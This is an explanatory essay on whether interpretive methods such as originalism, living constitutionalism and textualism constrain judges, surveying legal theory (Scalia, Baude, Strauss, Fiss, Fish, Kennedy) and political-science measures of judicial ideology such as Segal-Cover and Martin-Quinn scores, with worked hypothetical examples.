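# Do interpretive methods constrain judges? The evidence on originalism, living constitutionalism and ideology

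## What it means for an interpretive method to constrain a judge

An interpretive method is a stated rule about which sources decide what a legal text means and how much each source counts. Much of the debate over whether methods constrain judges is about the United States, where federal judges serve for life and can strike down laws that elected legislatures passed. Only a later decision or a constitutional amendment can undo the Supreme Court's reading of the Constitution, and an amendment needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Defenders of a method often say that it keeps judges from using this power to impose their own politics. Critics reply that justices vote according to their policy preferences, a theory political scientists call the attitudinal model, and then choose a method that fits the vote. Part of the disagreement arises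 because people use "constrain" to mean several different things.

In *Coy v. Iowa* (1988), the Supreme Court had to decide whether a trial court had violated the Sixth Amendment by letting two girls testify from behind a screen, so that they could not see the man they accused of sexually abusing them. The amendment, adopted in 1791, gives a criminal defendant the right "to be confronted with the witnesses against him".

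An originalist asks what those words meant to the public in 1791. If confrontation meant at least standing face to face with the accuser, the screen is unconstitutional, whatever people now think about the trauma of testifying. A living constitutionalist starts from how earlier courts have interpreted the clause, asks what the right is meant to protect, and considers whether a modern understanding of harm to children justifies an exception. She could decide either way. The Court sided with the defendant, at least where nobody had specifically found that these witnesses needed the screen. Justice Antonin Scalia (1989) used the case in his lecture *Originalism: The Lesser Evil* to point out that reading the Constitution by present values can shrink rights as well as expand them. So the choice of method does not consistently match what liberals or conservatives want.

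### The methods

Originalism is the view that judges are bound by the meaning a constitutional provision had when it was adopted. Whittington, a political scientist and originalist, divides this view into two claims in his survey *Originalism* (2013): adoption fixed the text's meaning, and that meaning has authority over the law today. Early originalists often spoke of what the framers intended. Most now look for original public meaning, which is what the text would have conveyed to the public of its time, so James Madison's private hopes for a clause do not count as its meaning.

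Living constitutionalism is a family of views that hold that constitutional meaning or doctrine may properly develop with precedent, practice and moral understanding. Its best-known slogan comes from *Trop v. Dulles* (1958), where the Supreme Court read the ban on "cruel and unusual punishments" in light of "evolving standards of decency". According to Coan and Surden's *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (2025), living constitutionalists share a doubt that judges can avoid moral and political judgment in constitutional cases and a belief that such judgment does more good than harm.

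Textualism is the view that judges should follow the ordinary meaning of a statute's words rather than its drafting history or general purpose. *Textualism's Defining Moment* (Eskridge, Slocum and Tobia, 2023) summarizes it as "the text, the whole text, and nothing but the text". Suppose a statute taxes "motor vehicles", and the committee that drafted it wrote in a report that it also wanted to tax bicycles. A textualist would not apply the tax to bicycles. The committee's report is an example of legislative history, which consists of reports, debates and drafts used as evidence of what a legislature meant.

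Each of the three names covers several conflicting views, so a finding about one judge's originalism or one scholar's living constitutionalism may not apply to other versions.

### The promise of constraint

Scalia defended originalism by arguing that the main danger in interpreting law is that judges will mistake their own predilections for the law. He doubted that any conscientious judge avoids this entirely. He thought the danger grows when judges are told to enforce values that are "fundamental to our society", because people find it very hard to distinguish those values from the ones they personally think most important. His example was the death penalty, which he said most nonoriginalists would strike down even though state and federal legislatures kept it widely in force. Under originalism the question is historical, so its answer does not depend on what the judge would like. Scalia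 thought the answer in this case was plain, since the Constitution itself refers to capital punishment.

The lecture claims less for originalism than its reputation suggests. Scalia conceded that good history is slow and difficult. Chief Justice Taft's opinion in *Myers v. United States* (1926), on the president's power to dismiss officials, was seventy pages long and took almost three years, yet Scalia complained that it settled in three sentences a point that needed far more work. He expected originalist judges to err mostly by projecting modern values onto the founding era, and he was content with the compromise that would result. He also thought that the two camps differed less in their decisions than in their theories, because most originalists, perhaps including himself, were "faint-hearted", and most of their opponents did not pretend that clear provisions, such as the minimum age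 for a president, had evolved. If Scalia was right, originalism should have some effect on outcomes, but not a dramatic one.

*Reading Law* (2012), which Scalia wrote with the lexicographer Bryan Garner, extended the case to legal texts of every kind. Scalia and Garner argue that judges should "ascribe to that text the meaning that it has borne from its inception" (quoted in a review in The New Republic). The book explains 57 valid canons of construction, which are rules of thumb for reading legal language, and rejects 13 "false notions". According to LawProse's page on the book, the case for this closer attention to words rests on democracy and the separation of powers. A judge who may depart from the text has more discretion to choose the result. Scalia had long claimed, as Eskridge and colleagues recount, that textualism makes the application of law predictable, objective and neutral.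 This claim can be tested, because if it is true, judges of opposed politics who apply textualism to the same statute should agree more often than they otherwise would.

### Whom the method is supposed to bind

William Baude, a law professor who defends originalism, took up Scalia's promise in "Originalism as a Constraint on Judges" (2017). He distinguishes external from internal constraint, a distinction he previewed in "My Scalia essay" on The Volokh Conspiracy. An external constraint helps other people judge the interpreter, because they can compare the decision with the standard and object when it falls short. An internal constraint lets interpreters bind themselves. Baude also describes two kinds of judge: the "willful" judge, who wants a particular result and will reach it, and the "puzzled" judge, who would gladly follow the law if she could tell what it was. He thinks originalism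 may be rather bad at stopping the willful judge and much better at guiding the puzzled one.

This is a large concession, since constraint was attractive largely because people feared willful judges. Law & Liberty's *Does Originalism Constrain Judges?* concedes less. It argues that even a vague clause has a history that supports only so many readings, and that a judge who picks a weak one faces an internal constraint, the discomfort of being dishonest, and an external one, the dissent that exposes the weakness. But exposure only constrains a judge who minds it, and only if the audience can tell weak history from strong.

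Some originalists consider constraint a secondary issue. Baude writes that if people chose constitutional theories for their power to constrain, "we would choose something else". Whittington doubts that any interpretive method is likely to restrict judicial discretion in practice. He writes that originalists now defend their method mainly because they consider it faithful to the Constitution, and rarely because it limits discretion.

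Whittington reports that constraint was a chief attraction of originalism for its first generation, who were reacting to the liberal Supreme Court of the 1950s and 1960s under Chief Justice Earl Warren. Coan and Surden call constraint historically the most influential argument for originalism and probably still the most important. They note that it also appears outside the academy, citing former White House counsel Don McGahn, who described wanting judges who would "read the law as it was written". Some scholars still make this argument. Solum, in *The Constraint Principle*, argues that without constraint by the constitutional text, living constitutionalism can make law less predictable and the judiciary more political. But his principle is about what judges ought to do, so it could be true even if judges regularly broke it.

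Evidence that originalism fails to restrain judges would therefore not refute someone who is an originalist for the sake of fidelity. Baude allows, however, that if a method provided very little constraint in any sense, this would be a clue that it gave a poor picture of the meaning it was meant to capture.

### What living constitutionalists offer instead

David Strauss (2013) argues in *Originalism, Conservatism, and Judicial Restraint* that originalism leaves judges free to do as they like, a charge usually made against living constitutionalism. Originalism asks judges to do intellectual history, a field in which an honest researcher often has to answer "I don't know". A judge has to decide the case even when the historical record is hopelessly confused, and can't switch to another topic as a historian could. Even when the history is clear, judges still have to work out how it applies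 to modern questions. The Fourth Amendment protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects" from unreasonable searches, but nobody in 1791 had a view on whether that includes wireless communications. The First Amendment covers films under current law, but Strauss thinks a judge who reaches that result by appealing to the purpose of free speech has stopped doing originalism, and could use purposes in the same way to justify almost anything.

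Strauss argues that the real restraint on judges is precedent. It settles routine cases, and in hard cases it limits the answers a judge can reach in good faith. His book *The Living Constitution* (2010) models constitutional law on the common law, the body of rules that English and American judges built up case by case. Judges may consider fairness and good policy only within the narrow range that precedent leaves open, as the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains. Change is supposed to be incremental, and an interpreter may contribute only "by continuing the evolution", a phrase of Strauss's quoted in a hostile review in Public Discourse (2010). The review in Jotwell notes that Strauss also claims his approach is more candid, because a common-law judge can admit that a view about fairness tipped the decision, while an originalist has to attribute the result to the founders.

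Scalia answered the argument from precedent before Strauss made it. If present values can override the solemnly adopted text of the Constitution, he asked, why should they not override an old Supreme Court decision? Strauss can reply that courts do follow precedent, a claim researchers can check. But precedent that judges must follow "in good faith" binds a judge who wants to be bound, so in Baude's terms Strauss too is offering mainly an internal constraint. And since many living constitutionalists welcome moral judgment by judges, some of them would not count a looser constraint as a failure.

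### Three senses of constraint

Baude distinguishes constraints by who enforces them. There are also three possible accounts of what one would expect to observe if a method constrained judges.

An interpretive method can constrain a judge in three senses. In the first, the judge feels that the method rules out results she would have liked. In the second, the method affects outcomes, so her decisions would have been different if she had used another method. In the third, the method constrains ideology by narrowing the ideological gap, which is the difference between how often judges of opposed politics reach a given result.

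None of these guarantees the others, as a hypothetical example illustrates. Suppose conservative judges and liberal judges each hear the same 100 challenges to some kind of regulation. Under the old method, the conservatives strike down the law in 20 cases and the liberals in 10, a gap of 10 percentage points. The table gives four possible results of switching to a new method.

| What happens under the new method | Conservative judges | Liberal judges | Gap, in points |
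|---|---|---|---|
| Judges feel bound, decisions stay the same | 20% → 20% | 10% → 10% | 10 → 10 |
| Both groups strike down more, conservatives far more | 20% → 40% | 10% → 15% | 10 → 25 |
| Both groups shift equally | 20% → 50% | 10% → 40% | 10 → 10 |
| The groups converge | 20% → 15% | 10% → 15% | 10 → 0 |

In the second row, the method changed at least 25 of the 200 decisions, so an originalist could fairly say that it has force. But the gap more than doubled, which gives a litigant more reason than before to care which judge hears the case. Anyone who cites the 25 changed decisions as proof that the method restrains politics is confusing two senses of "constrain".

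The third row bears on the common complaint that originalism's results lean conservative. Dorf on Law's *How Determinate is Originalism in Practice?* (2017), a sceptical post, grants that honest research could sometimes produce such a lean. If "commerce" among the states originally meant only trade, judges of any politics who follow original meaning will uphold fewer federal laws. Lopsided results are therefore compatible with strong constraint. If liberal and conservative judges applied the same method to the same materials and split along party lines, that would count against constraint.

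In the last row, the total number of laws struck down is 30 both before and after. A researcher who looked only at the overall rate would see no change, even though the method has removed the influence of ideology on how often the two groups strike laws down. Closing the gap between the groups would not make it a good method, since requiring judges to toss a coin would also close it.

Judges who share an ideology can also disagree. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), Scalia and Clarence Thomas, both conservative originalists, examined the history of free speech and reached opposite conclusions about an Ohio election law. The case shows how much originalism leaves open, as Strauss argues, but it is not evidence that judges settle those open questions according to their politics.

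As for the first row, judges can sincerely feel bound by a method that changes none of their decisions. One explanation is motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach a desired conclusion, usually without noticing. Strauss describes how this might happen to an originalist judge. The judge believes that the founders were sensible people and that he is too, so where the record is unclear, he finds that they thought much as he does. Living constitutionalists who look for the best reading of a line of precedents run the same risk.

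### What each kind of evidence can test

Legal theorists can work out how many answers a method leaves open, which helps show whether it could bind a judge who wanted to follow it. Voting records show the size of the ideological gap but not how the same judges would have voted under another method. When a court switches methods, a before-and-after comparison can measure the effect on both outcomes and the ideological gap, provided the mix of cases and judges stayed much the same. Experimenters can assign a method at random, which is the best way to establish cause, though their subjects are often not judges and the cases are hypothetical.

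Historians test external constraint when they check a judge's account of the past, because they find out whether outsiders can identify a bad application of the method. Close readers of opinions can look for judges who switch methods without explanation or follow one to a result they dislike. Researchers can give a language model the same case repeatedly under different stated principles and observe how the outcomes change. Nobody can do this with a sitting judge, though results for the model may not hold for people. Felt constraint has little evidence beyond judges' own testimony, and a judge engaged in motivated reasoning would testify in the same terms as one whom the method had really constrained.

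## Arguments from legal theory and professional craft

To decide a hard case with any interpretive method, a judge must first choose which sources count, how broadly to read the provision, how strong the evidence must be before she treats its meaning as settled, which side has to persuade her, and what to do if the meaning doesn't resolve the case. Those who doubt that methods constrain judges argue that politics can influence each of these choices even when the judge follows her method. Their opponents reply that legal training settles most of the choices that a written method leaves open.

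### Five choices in one case

An originalist judge could either uphold or strike down the Michigan law at issue in *Goesaert v. Cleary* (1948). The law barred women from working as bartenders in the state's larger cities unless the bar's male owner was their husband or father, so a woman who owned a bar could not tend it herself. The Equal Protection Clause, part of the Fourteenth Amendment of 1868, forbids a state to "deny to any person within its jurisdiction the equal protection of the laws". The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1948 and disapproved that decision in 1976.

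The result depends largely on which sources an originalist judge uses. Besides the framers' intentions and public meaning, Berger (2013), in *Originalism's Pretenses*, lists what the ratifiers understood and how people at the time expected a provision to apply. Sex discrimination was widely accepted in 1868, and the framers and ratifiers plausibly did not think they were ending it. A judge who relies on expected applications therefore upholds the bartender law, while one who relies on public meaning can reason that women were "persons" in 1868, as they are now, and strike it down. Berger recounts that Scalia sometimes argued that nobody in 1868 expected the clause to reach sex discrimination, but said in 2013 that "of course" the amendment covers women.

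A judge who settles on public meaning still has to choose a level of generality. If "equal protection of the laws" was a term of art for freedom from racial discrimination, women and men have an equal right not to suffer racial discrimination, and Michigan wins. If the phrase banned caste in general, Michigan loses. Berger finds the caste reading more persuasive, but adds that a reasonable observer in 1868 could have believed both that the amendment ended all systems of caste and that it left sex discrimination alone. In that case the history supports both answers, and originalism has no neutral rule for choosing between them.

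Suppose the judge has read everything and thinks it 60% likely that the clause bans caste in general and 40% likely that it covers only race. If she treats a meaning as settled once it is more likely than not, the bartender wins. If she requires about 80% confidence, neither reading qualifies, and the result depends on who bears the burden of persuasion. She upholds the law if she presumes that laws are constitutional, because the bartender must then prove that the clause bans caste in general. But if she presumes liberty, as the originalist Randy Barnett recommends, Michigan must prove that the clause permits the law, and she strikes it down. The result changes even though her beliefs about 1868 stay the same. The Supreme Court has also moved the burden. In 1948 it was satisfied that Michigan's legislators could have had a reason for the law, while in *United States v. Virginia* (1996) it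 required the state to justify treating the sexes differently.

Finally, the meaning may be clear but too general to decide the case. Even if the clause bans caste legislation, a judge must still decide whether a rule about who may serve drinks, with an exception for owners' families, is caste legislation or a clumsy safety measure. Originalists call answering such questions "construction", and many of them concede, as Berger notes, that original meaning then only rules out some answers. One judge might defer to the legislature and uphold the law. Another might apply means-end scrutiny, which asks how important a law's aim is and how well the law serves it. She would ask how keeping a woman from working in her own bar protects her, and would probably strike the law down.

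A living constitutionalist deciding the case in 1948 would have faced much the same choices. The Court had never used the clause to strike down a law for discriminating against women, so the precedents favoured Michigan if she read them as being about race, and the bartender if she read them as being about status fixed at birth. Views of women's work were changing, but she would have had to decide how many people must share a moral view before a court enforces it. Berger accepts that other methods constrain judges no better than originalism does, but he objects that originalists promise a certainty they cannot deliver.

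### How far the indeterminacy goes

Coan and Surden propose a "law of conservation of judgment", under which a value judgment removed from one stage of interpretation reappears at another. They apply the idea to corpus linguistics, in which researchers search large collections of old texts to see how people used a phrase. Even if the search is systematic, someone has to choose the texts and definitions and decide which context matters.

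They admit that the analogy with physics is rough, and it does not show that every method leaves the same amount of discretion. A judge could announce in advance that she will always follow expected applications, accept whatever is more likely than not, put the burden on the challenger, and defer to the legislature when in doubt. She could then decide the bartender's case almost mechanically. Choosing those rules would take judgment, perhaps political judgment, but she would make the choice once, before she knew who the parties would be.

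So the five choices threaten constraint mainly when judges make them afresh in each case, as Berger thinks they do. He writes that judges are less immersed in theory than scholars and draw on whichever historical or textual evidence supports the conclusion they want. A researcher could check this by following the same judge across cases.

Scholars in critical legal studies, a left-wing movement in American law schools that peaked in the 1980s, often argued that existing law lets a judge justify any result she wants in any case. *On the Indeterminacy Crisis* (Solum 1987) describes several techniques they used to support this claim. One was to find a counterrule for every rule. In contract law, for example, a promise to do more under an existing contract is unenforceable if the other side gives nothing in return, but a judge can still enforce it by finding that the parties cancelled the old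 contract and made a new one. Another technique was to attack the theories behind the rules, for instance by arguing that contract law tries to serve both individual autonomy and community, which conflict.

Solum replies that a rule can determine the outcome of cases even when people disagree about what justifies it. He grants that this disagreement affects outcomes when judges use a rule's justification to work out how to apply it, which they often do.

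The claim about "any case" is too strong, as a small change to the Michigan law shows. After the Civil War, Southern states passed "Black Codes" that restricted the work freed people could do, and the framers of the Fourteenth Amendment wanted to end such laws. If Michigan had prohibited Black people, instead of women, from tending bar, then intentions, expected applications and public meaning would all have counted against the law. Both the narrow and the broad reading would cover the case, the evidence would meet any plausible standard, and nothing would be left for construction. A judge could still uphold the law, but not by honestly following any of these methods. Indeterminacy in some cases therefore does not show indeterminacy in all, though unclear cases are overrepresented among those that reach a supreme court.

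### Craft and the interpretive community

The best-known example of the counterrule technique is a list that Karl Llewellyn, a leading American legal realist, published in 1950. It paired each canon for reading statutes with one that supported the opposite reading. Yet in *The Common Law Tradition* (1960) he argued that appellate decisions are reasonably predictable. He attributed this to fourteen "steadying factors", including judges' legal training, deciding in groups and the duty to publish an opinion.

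The two positions are compatible if knowing which canon to use is a skill. In *Colloquium on Owen Fiss' "Objectivity and Interpretation" and "Judging as a Practice"*, Mautner (2007) explains that Llewellyn saw judging as a craft whose dos and don'ts judges absorb through experience. On this view, judges in the same legal system will handle similar problems in similar ways, even where the written rules would allow them to differ.

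Owen Fiss argued in "Objectivity and Interpretation" (1982) that "disciplining rules" constrain a judge's decisions. These rules are professional norms, and the lawyers and judges who recognize their authority make up an "interpretive community". For Fiss, a judge who follows the rules decides impersonally and in that sense objectively.

An objective decision can still be incorrect. Fiss wrote that *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), which upheld racial segregation, and *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), which struck it down in public schools, may both have been objective, though only one was correct. He thought the disciplining rules could also show which one was correct. The judges in *Plessy* may have failed to grasp the ideal of equality in the Fourteenth Amendment, or wrongly assumed that Black Americans had imposed the insult of segregation on themselves. But if judges could follow the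 rules and still decide either way on segregation, the rules left room for the most important disagreement in the history of the Equal Protection Clause.

Mautner supports this objection with cases from Israel. A group of Orthodox Jews gave a television interview, learned that it would air on the Sabbath, and asked a court to stop the broadcast. One judge could give priority to free speech and another to freedom of religion, both in good faith and within professional norms. Mautner believes all the interesting cases are like this, including most of the questions before higher courts. He gives examples rather than a count, so the lecture cannot establish how common such cases are.

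Stanley Fish, a literary theorist who also wrote about law, objected that judges have to interpret Fiss's disciplining rules too, and that any rules for interpreting those rules would themselves need interpreting. He thought that judges are constrained by their training instead, because a trained judge already sees some arguments as serious and others as hopeless.

Fish (1987), in *Dennis Martinez and the Uses of Theory*, compares theories of judging to advice given to a baseball pitcher. A reporter asked the pitcher Dennis Martinez what advice his manager had just given him, and Martinez replied that he had been told to throw strikes and keep the other team off the bases. This advice is unnecessary for someone who can pitch and useless to someone who can't. Fish argues that judges likewise do not consult a theory to reach a decision, and use one only to justify a decision they reached on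 other grounds. If he is right, post-hoc rationalization (giving reasons that did not produce the decision) is a normal part of judging and not a sign of dishonesty.

If he is right, changing judges' method is unlikely to restrain them. But one of his main examples involves a different kind of theory. In it, judges who must decide whether someone is dead disagree about whether facts and meanings ultimately come from nature or from human convention. Neither theory would help a judge decide where to look for evidence. Textualism does affect that decision, since a judge who follows it disregards committee reports, and disregarding them can change the result.

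Fish acknowledges that he uses "theory" narrowly, to mean a formula that guides a practice from outside it. An interpretive method that lawyers absorb in law school may not be a theory in this sense, so his argument leaves open whether such a method affects decisions. Mautner agrees with Fish that judges work mostly by habit, but thinks Fish neglects the moments Fiss had emphasized, when a judge stops to weigh the options.

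### A judge who wants a particular result

In *Freedom and Constraint in Adjudication*, Duncan Kennedy (1986), a founder of critical legal studies, imagines being a judge in a case where "the law" seems to conflict with "how-I-want-to-come-out". Hogan (2015) summarizes the story in *The Misplaced Role of Phenomenology in Duncan Kennedy's Theory of Legal Interpretation*. Striking bus drivers in Boston are lying down in front of buses driven by non-union replacements, and the judge must decide whether to order the strikers to stop. He wants to rule for them, but a rule against interfering with the owner's means of production seems to settle the case. He then realizes that he might treat the protest as speech protected by the First Amendment, and feels free. But he has sworn an oath to uphold the law, and if he justifies his decision badly, other lawyers will criticize him and he will have less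 authority in later cases.

This judge wants a result, as Baude's willful judge does, but will give it up if he cannot find a respectable argument for it, so he fits neither of Baude's types.

Kennedy's later restatement, *A Left Phenomenological Critique of the Hart/Kelsen Theory of Legal Interpretation* (2007), compares legal materials to a craftsman's medium, which resists only when somebody tries to shape it. On his account, calling a rule determinate means that a judge tried to change what it seemed to require and had not succeeded by the time the work ended. How far the judge gets depends on time, strategy, skill and the rule itself, though Kennedy thinks nobody can know how much of the resistance comes from the rule. He rejects both the view that law never determines outcomes and the view that there is always a right answer. He says that judges and other jurists constantly accept readings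 of the law that they think unjust.

Hogan thinks Kennedy's story better supports the theory it was meant to undermine. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that rules have a core of clear applications and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones. For example, a rule against vehicles in the park clearly applies to a car. Kennedy's judge starts with the impression that the rule is clear, and only then looks for a way around it. Hogan argues that the best explanation of that first impression is that the rule really was clear.

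Hogan also points out that a judge's sense of freedom could be self-deception and his sense of constraint an illusion. Ribeiro (2024), in *A constitutional judge at work*, gives a first-person account of feeling both free and constrained on a constitutional court, so Kennedy's description is not only a professor's invention. But the essay is weak confirmation because Ribeiro wrote it as a tribute to Kennedy and in Kennedy's manner. Neither account shows that the judge would have decided differently without the constraint he felt.

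### Shared politics and divided audiences

Llewellyn's evidence for craft was that judges' decisions are predictable, but shared politics could also make them predictable. Kennedy claims that virtually all judges in capitalist countries hold moderate left or moderate right views. People with more radical aims do not become judges, so nobody who could reinterpret many of the basic rules wants to. The law of trespass might look less clear if some judges wanted to abolish private property.

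Neal Devins and Lawrence Baum argue in *The Company They Keep* (2019) that judges' professional audience has divided. They think justices care about the respect of the people they identify with, including other lawyers, academics and journalists. For much of the twentieth century these elites were less divided by party than they are now, and their approval helped draw some Republican appointees to the left. As the elites polarized, conservative justices gained an audience of their own, particularly in the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers founded in 1982. Originalism has high standing there. Devins and Baum note that since 2010 every Republican appointee on the Supreme Court has been to the right of every Democratic appointee.

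Presidents could have produced the same split by choosing nominees more carefully for their ideology, so the pattern alone does not show that audiences caused it. If Devins and Baum are right, however, Fiss's mechanism could be working in two communities at once, each with its own disciplining rules. Judges in both would feel bound, and some would decide cases differently as a result, yet the ideological gap would widen. Baude's external constraint would also weaken, because justices would lose little when the other side criticized their history, whether the critics were liberal professors or the Federalist Society.

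### What the theories predict

These accounts lead to different expectations about how judges behave.

| Account | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Strong indeterminacy: law can justify any result in any case | Judges of opposed politics split as often over clear provisions as over vague ones |
| Llewellyn and Fiss | Lawyers can predict decisions without knowing the judges' politics, and judges agree more than laypeople with the same range of political views |
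| Fish | A new stated method changes how judges write opinions but not how they decide, unless their training changes too |
| Kennedy | The ideological gap grows with the stakes and with the time and skill that judges can spend on a case |
| Devins and Baum | The gap grows as legal elites divide, even if judges' stated methods stay the same |

Kennedy's row is the most surprising. If Kennedy is right, judges with more time to study the law won't necessarily follow it more closely, because the extra time also helps them find a way around a rule they dislike. A court with few cases and able clerks could then be more ideological than a busy trial court. A simple comparison of the two would not settle the matter, because they hear different cases. Experimenters can avoid this problem by giving judges and laypeople the same case.

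Dorf on Law argues that honest originalism should lean conservative on average because it looks backward. But today's Republican platform is a recent mixture of causes, and some of them do not preserve any earlier understanding of the Constitution, such as opposition to campaign finance laws. An honest originalist's votes should therefore fall somewhat right of centre and vary a good deal from issue to issue. A record that closely matched the platform would suggest that the method was not constraining the judge much. This comparison works better for a whole career than for one line of cases, where the history may favour the platform.

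Craft is harder to tell from shared politics, because both lead judges with similar training and similar views to agree. Comparing judges who have the same training but opposed politics can help separate the two, and polarization has made such judges easier to find. If craft still binds them, they should disagree about cases like the woman bartender's, where the five choices matter, but still agree about cases like the Black bartender's, where those choices don't matter. If judges used to agree only because they shared political views, disagreement should spread to questions that lawyers once considered settled.

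## Measuring judicial ideology and the circularity problem

To find out whether an interpretive method narrows the gap between judges with opposing politics, researchers first need to know the judges' politics. They can't observe this directly, so they infer it from the appointing president's party, from what journalists wrote about the judge before she joined the court, or from her votes. Votes give the most accurate predictions, but they also reflect the judge's interpretive method, so they are a poor way to separate method from politics.

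### The attitudinal model

Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth, the political scientists who did most to develop the attitudinal model, hold that Supreme Court justices vote by comparing the facts of a case with their own ideological values. In a case about a police search, for instance, each justice has a point beyond which she finds a search too intrusive. A conservative justice might accept a warrantless search of a car but object to one of a bedroom, while a liberal justice objects to both. Segal and Spaeth wrote of the then chief justice, "Rehnquist votes the way he does because he is extremely conservative" (quoted in Pinello 1999, *Linking Party to Judicial Ideology in American Courts*). They built the model for the Supreme Court because its justices have life tenure, choose which cases to hear, and answer to no higher court.

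For *The Behavior of Supreme Court Justices When Their Behavior Counts the Most* (2013), Stone, a law professor, asked colleagues to name the most important constitutional decisions since 2000 and kept the twenty named most often. He then asked acquaintances who were not lawyers whether a conservative legislator would support each of the laws at issue. Five justices had a reputation as very conservative and six as moderately liberal. Of the 148 votes these eleven cast, 145 matched what a legislator of the same politics would have wanted. Both groups voted to strike down the law 53% of the time, though they voted against different laws, so a general commitment to judicial restraint cannot explain the pattern.

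Stone calls his study informal, and law professors probably remember the cases that split the Court better than those that didn't. But the gap is also large in a broader set of civil liberties cases, where the same conservatives voted for the conservative side about 83% of the time and the same liberals did so about 27% of the time.

Ward Farnsworth's study of criminal appeals, described in Fischman and Law's *What Is Judicial Ideology, and How Should We Measure It?* (2009), bears more directly on method. Farnsworth compared how often each justice sided with the defendant in constitutional cases and in statutory ones. The two groups involve very different legal materials, so a justice who follows the materials might well favour defendants in one and prosecutors in the other. In divided cases, however, each justice sided with defendants almost equally often in both groups, and the correlation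 across justices was 97%. Fischman and Law conclude that views about crime matter more to these votes than the difference between the two kinds of law. A justice could also produce this pattern by demanding clear legal authority before the state punishes anyone, which is partly a legal principle and partly a political one.

### Measures that do not use votes

The simplest measure of a judge's ideology is the party of the appointing president. Pinello, who combined the results of earlier studies, called party a dependable yardstick for ideology. But Republican presidents appointed both Scalia and John Paul Stevens, who ended up at opposite ideological ends of the Court.

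Such mismatches between party and ideology make ideology look less important than it is. Fischman and Law give an example in which liberal judges always vote for the liberal side and conservative judges never do. If 80% of Democratic appointees are liberal and 80% of Republican appointees are conservative, Democratic appointees vote for the liberal side 80% of the time and Republican appointees 20% of the time. The gap between the parties is 60 percentage points, although the gap between liberals and conservatives is 100.

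This also complicates comparisons over time. Suppose presidents become more careful in choosing judges, so that 95% of appointees share their party's ideology. The gap between the parties' appointees then grows from 60 points to 90, even though neither liberals nor conservatives have changed how they vote. If the Court had recently adopted originalism, an observer could easily attribute the wider gap to originalism by mistake.

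Party may also measure partisan loyalty, not just ideology. Epstein, Martin and Quinn (2023), in *Measuring Political Preferences*, describe an experiment in which people's opinion of a welfare plan depended more on which party had endorsed it than on how generous it was. If judges behave similarly, some of the gap between the two parties' appointees reflects loyalty rather than views about policy. To tell the two apart, Epstein and colleagues suggest studying election and voting disputes, where it is often clear what each party wants.

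Segal and Cover (1989), in *Ideological Values and the Votes of U.S. Supreme Court Justices*, wanted a more precise measure that was still independent of the justices' votes. They collected editorials about each nominee, published before the Senate confirmed them, from two liberal-leaning and two conservative-leaning newspapers. They coded each relevant paragraph as liberal, moderate or conservative according to how it described the nominee. The score is the number of liberal paragraphs minus the number of conservative ones, divided by the total. A nominee with six liberal, two moderate and two conservative paragraphs scores 0.4 on a scale from −1 to +1. Many later researchers convert the scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

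### Scores estimated from votes

Martin and Quinn (2002), in *Dynamic Ideal Point Estimation via Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, used votes to give each justice an ideal point, a number that places her on a left-right scale. They assume that reversing the lower court and affirming it each correspond to a point on the same scale, and that a justice tends to choose the closer one, with some random variation. This leads to a simple formula:

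Probability of a vote to reverse = Φ(α + βθ)

Here θ is the justice's ideal point. For each case, α measures how attractive reversal is to a justice whose ideal point is zero, and β measures how sharply the case divides left from right, and in which direction. The cumulative normal distribution function, Φ, converts the total into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%.

Suppose justices A, B and C have ideal points of −1, 0 and +1, where higher numbers are more conservative. The table gives the chance that each votes to reverse in three invented cases.

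| Case | α | β | A (−1) | B (0) | C (+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gun owner appeals a conviction under a firearms law | 0 | 1 | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| A prisoner appeals a death sentence | 0.5 | −1 | 93% | 69% | 31% |
| A taxpayer appeals over a miscalculated deadline | 1 | 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% |

A researcher sees only the votes and has to infer the ideal points from them. Suppose C alone votes to reverse in the gun case, while in the death penalty case A and B vote to reverse and C votes to affirm. With the ideal points above, the chance of exactly these votes is about 16%. If C's ideal point were −1, like A's, it would be about 0.3%, or 55 times lower. So two cases are already good evidence that C's ideal point is not close to A's. If all three vote for the taxpayer, their votes give no information about who is to the left of whom, and Martin and Quinn leave unanimous cases out.

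The real calculation estimates the ideal points and the case numbers together. Martin and Quinn used 3,450 cases from the 1953 to 1999 terms and let each justice's ideal point drift from one term to the next. They found, for instance, that Harry Blackmun began well to the right of centre and retired well to the left. The Martin-Quinn Scores website now publishes estimates going back to the 1937 term.

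Votes alone cannot show which end of the scale is conservative, because reversing the sign of every θ and every β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Martin and Quinn set the direction by assuming in advance roughly where nine justices started, with Rehnquist on the right and Thurgood Marshall on the left. Fischman and Law therefore suggest reading "liberal" on this scale as "Brennan-like", after William Brennan, a leading liberal on the Court.

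The model correctly classified 76% of the votes, against a baseline of 63%, the share of cases in which the Court reversed. This is a modest improvement, given that Martin and Quinn fit the model to the same votes.

Comparing scores across decades is risky because the model assumes that the mix of cases does not shift to the left or right. Fischman and Law note that the scores rate the Court's middle justice as more conservative in the 1972 term than in the 2004 term, which few constitutional scholars would accept. The Court established a right to abortion in the 1972 term by seven votes to two. Bailey's alternative scores, which also draw on positions that politicians took on the same issues, avoid this result but have other oddities.

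### An originalist with a conservative score

Suppose that Justice C is an originalist with no opinion about gun control or the death penalty. She votes for the gun owner because she thinks the Second Amendment originally protected his weapon, and against the prisoner because the Constitution refers to capital punishment. A justice who opposed gun control and supported the death penalty as policy would cast the same votes, so both would receive an ideal point of +1. If a researcher then reported that C's conservative ideology predicts her votes, he would have found only that she votes consistently.

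A justice with a different method can get a liberal score in the same way. Stone observes that the six liberals' votes in his twenty cases almost perfectly fit a theory the Court sketched in *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938). Under that theory, judges should be most suspicious of laws that obstruct the political process or target unpopular minorities. The liberals' votes in these cases would look the same whether they followed the theory regardless of its results or favored it because they liked the results.

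Part of this circularity is easy to remove. As Epstein and colleagues point out, if we call a judge conservative because she casts conservative votes, we can only conclude that her votes predict her votes. Researchers can avoid this by estimating ideology from one set of cases and using that estimate to predict votes in another. One team studying how war affects civil liberties decisions, for example, excluded civil liberties cases when calculating ideal points. But this would not help with Justice C. Her originalism affected her votes in the other cases too, so her score would still be conservative and predict her votes.

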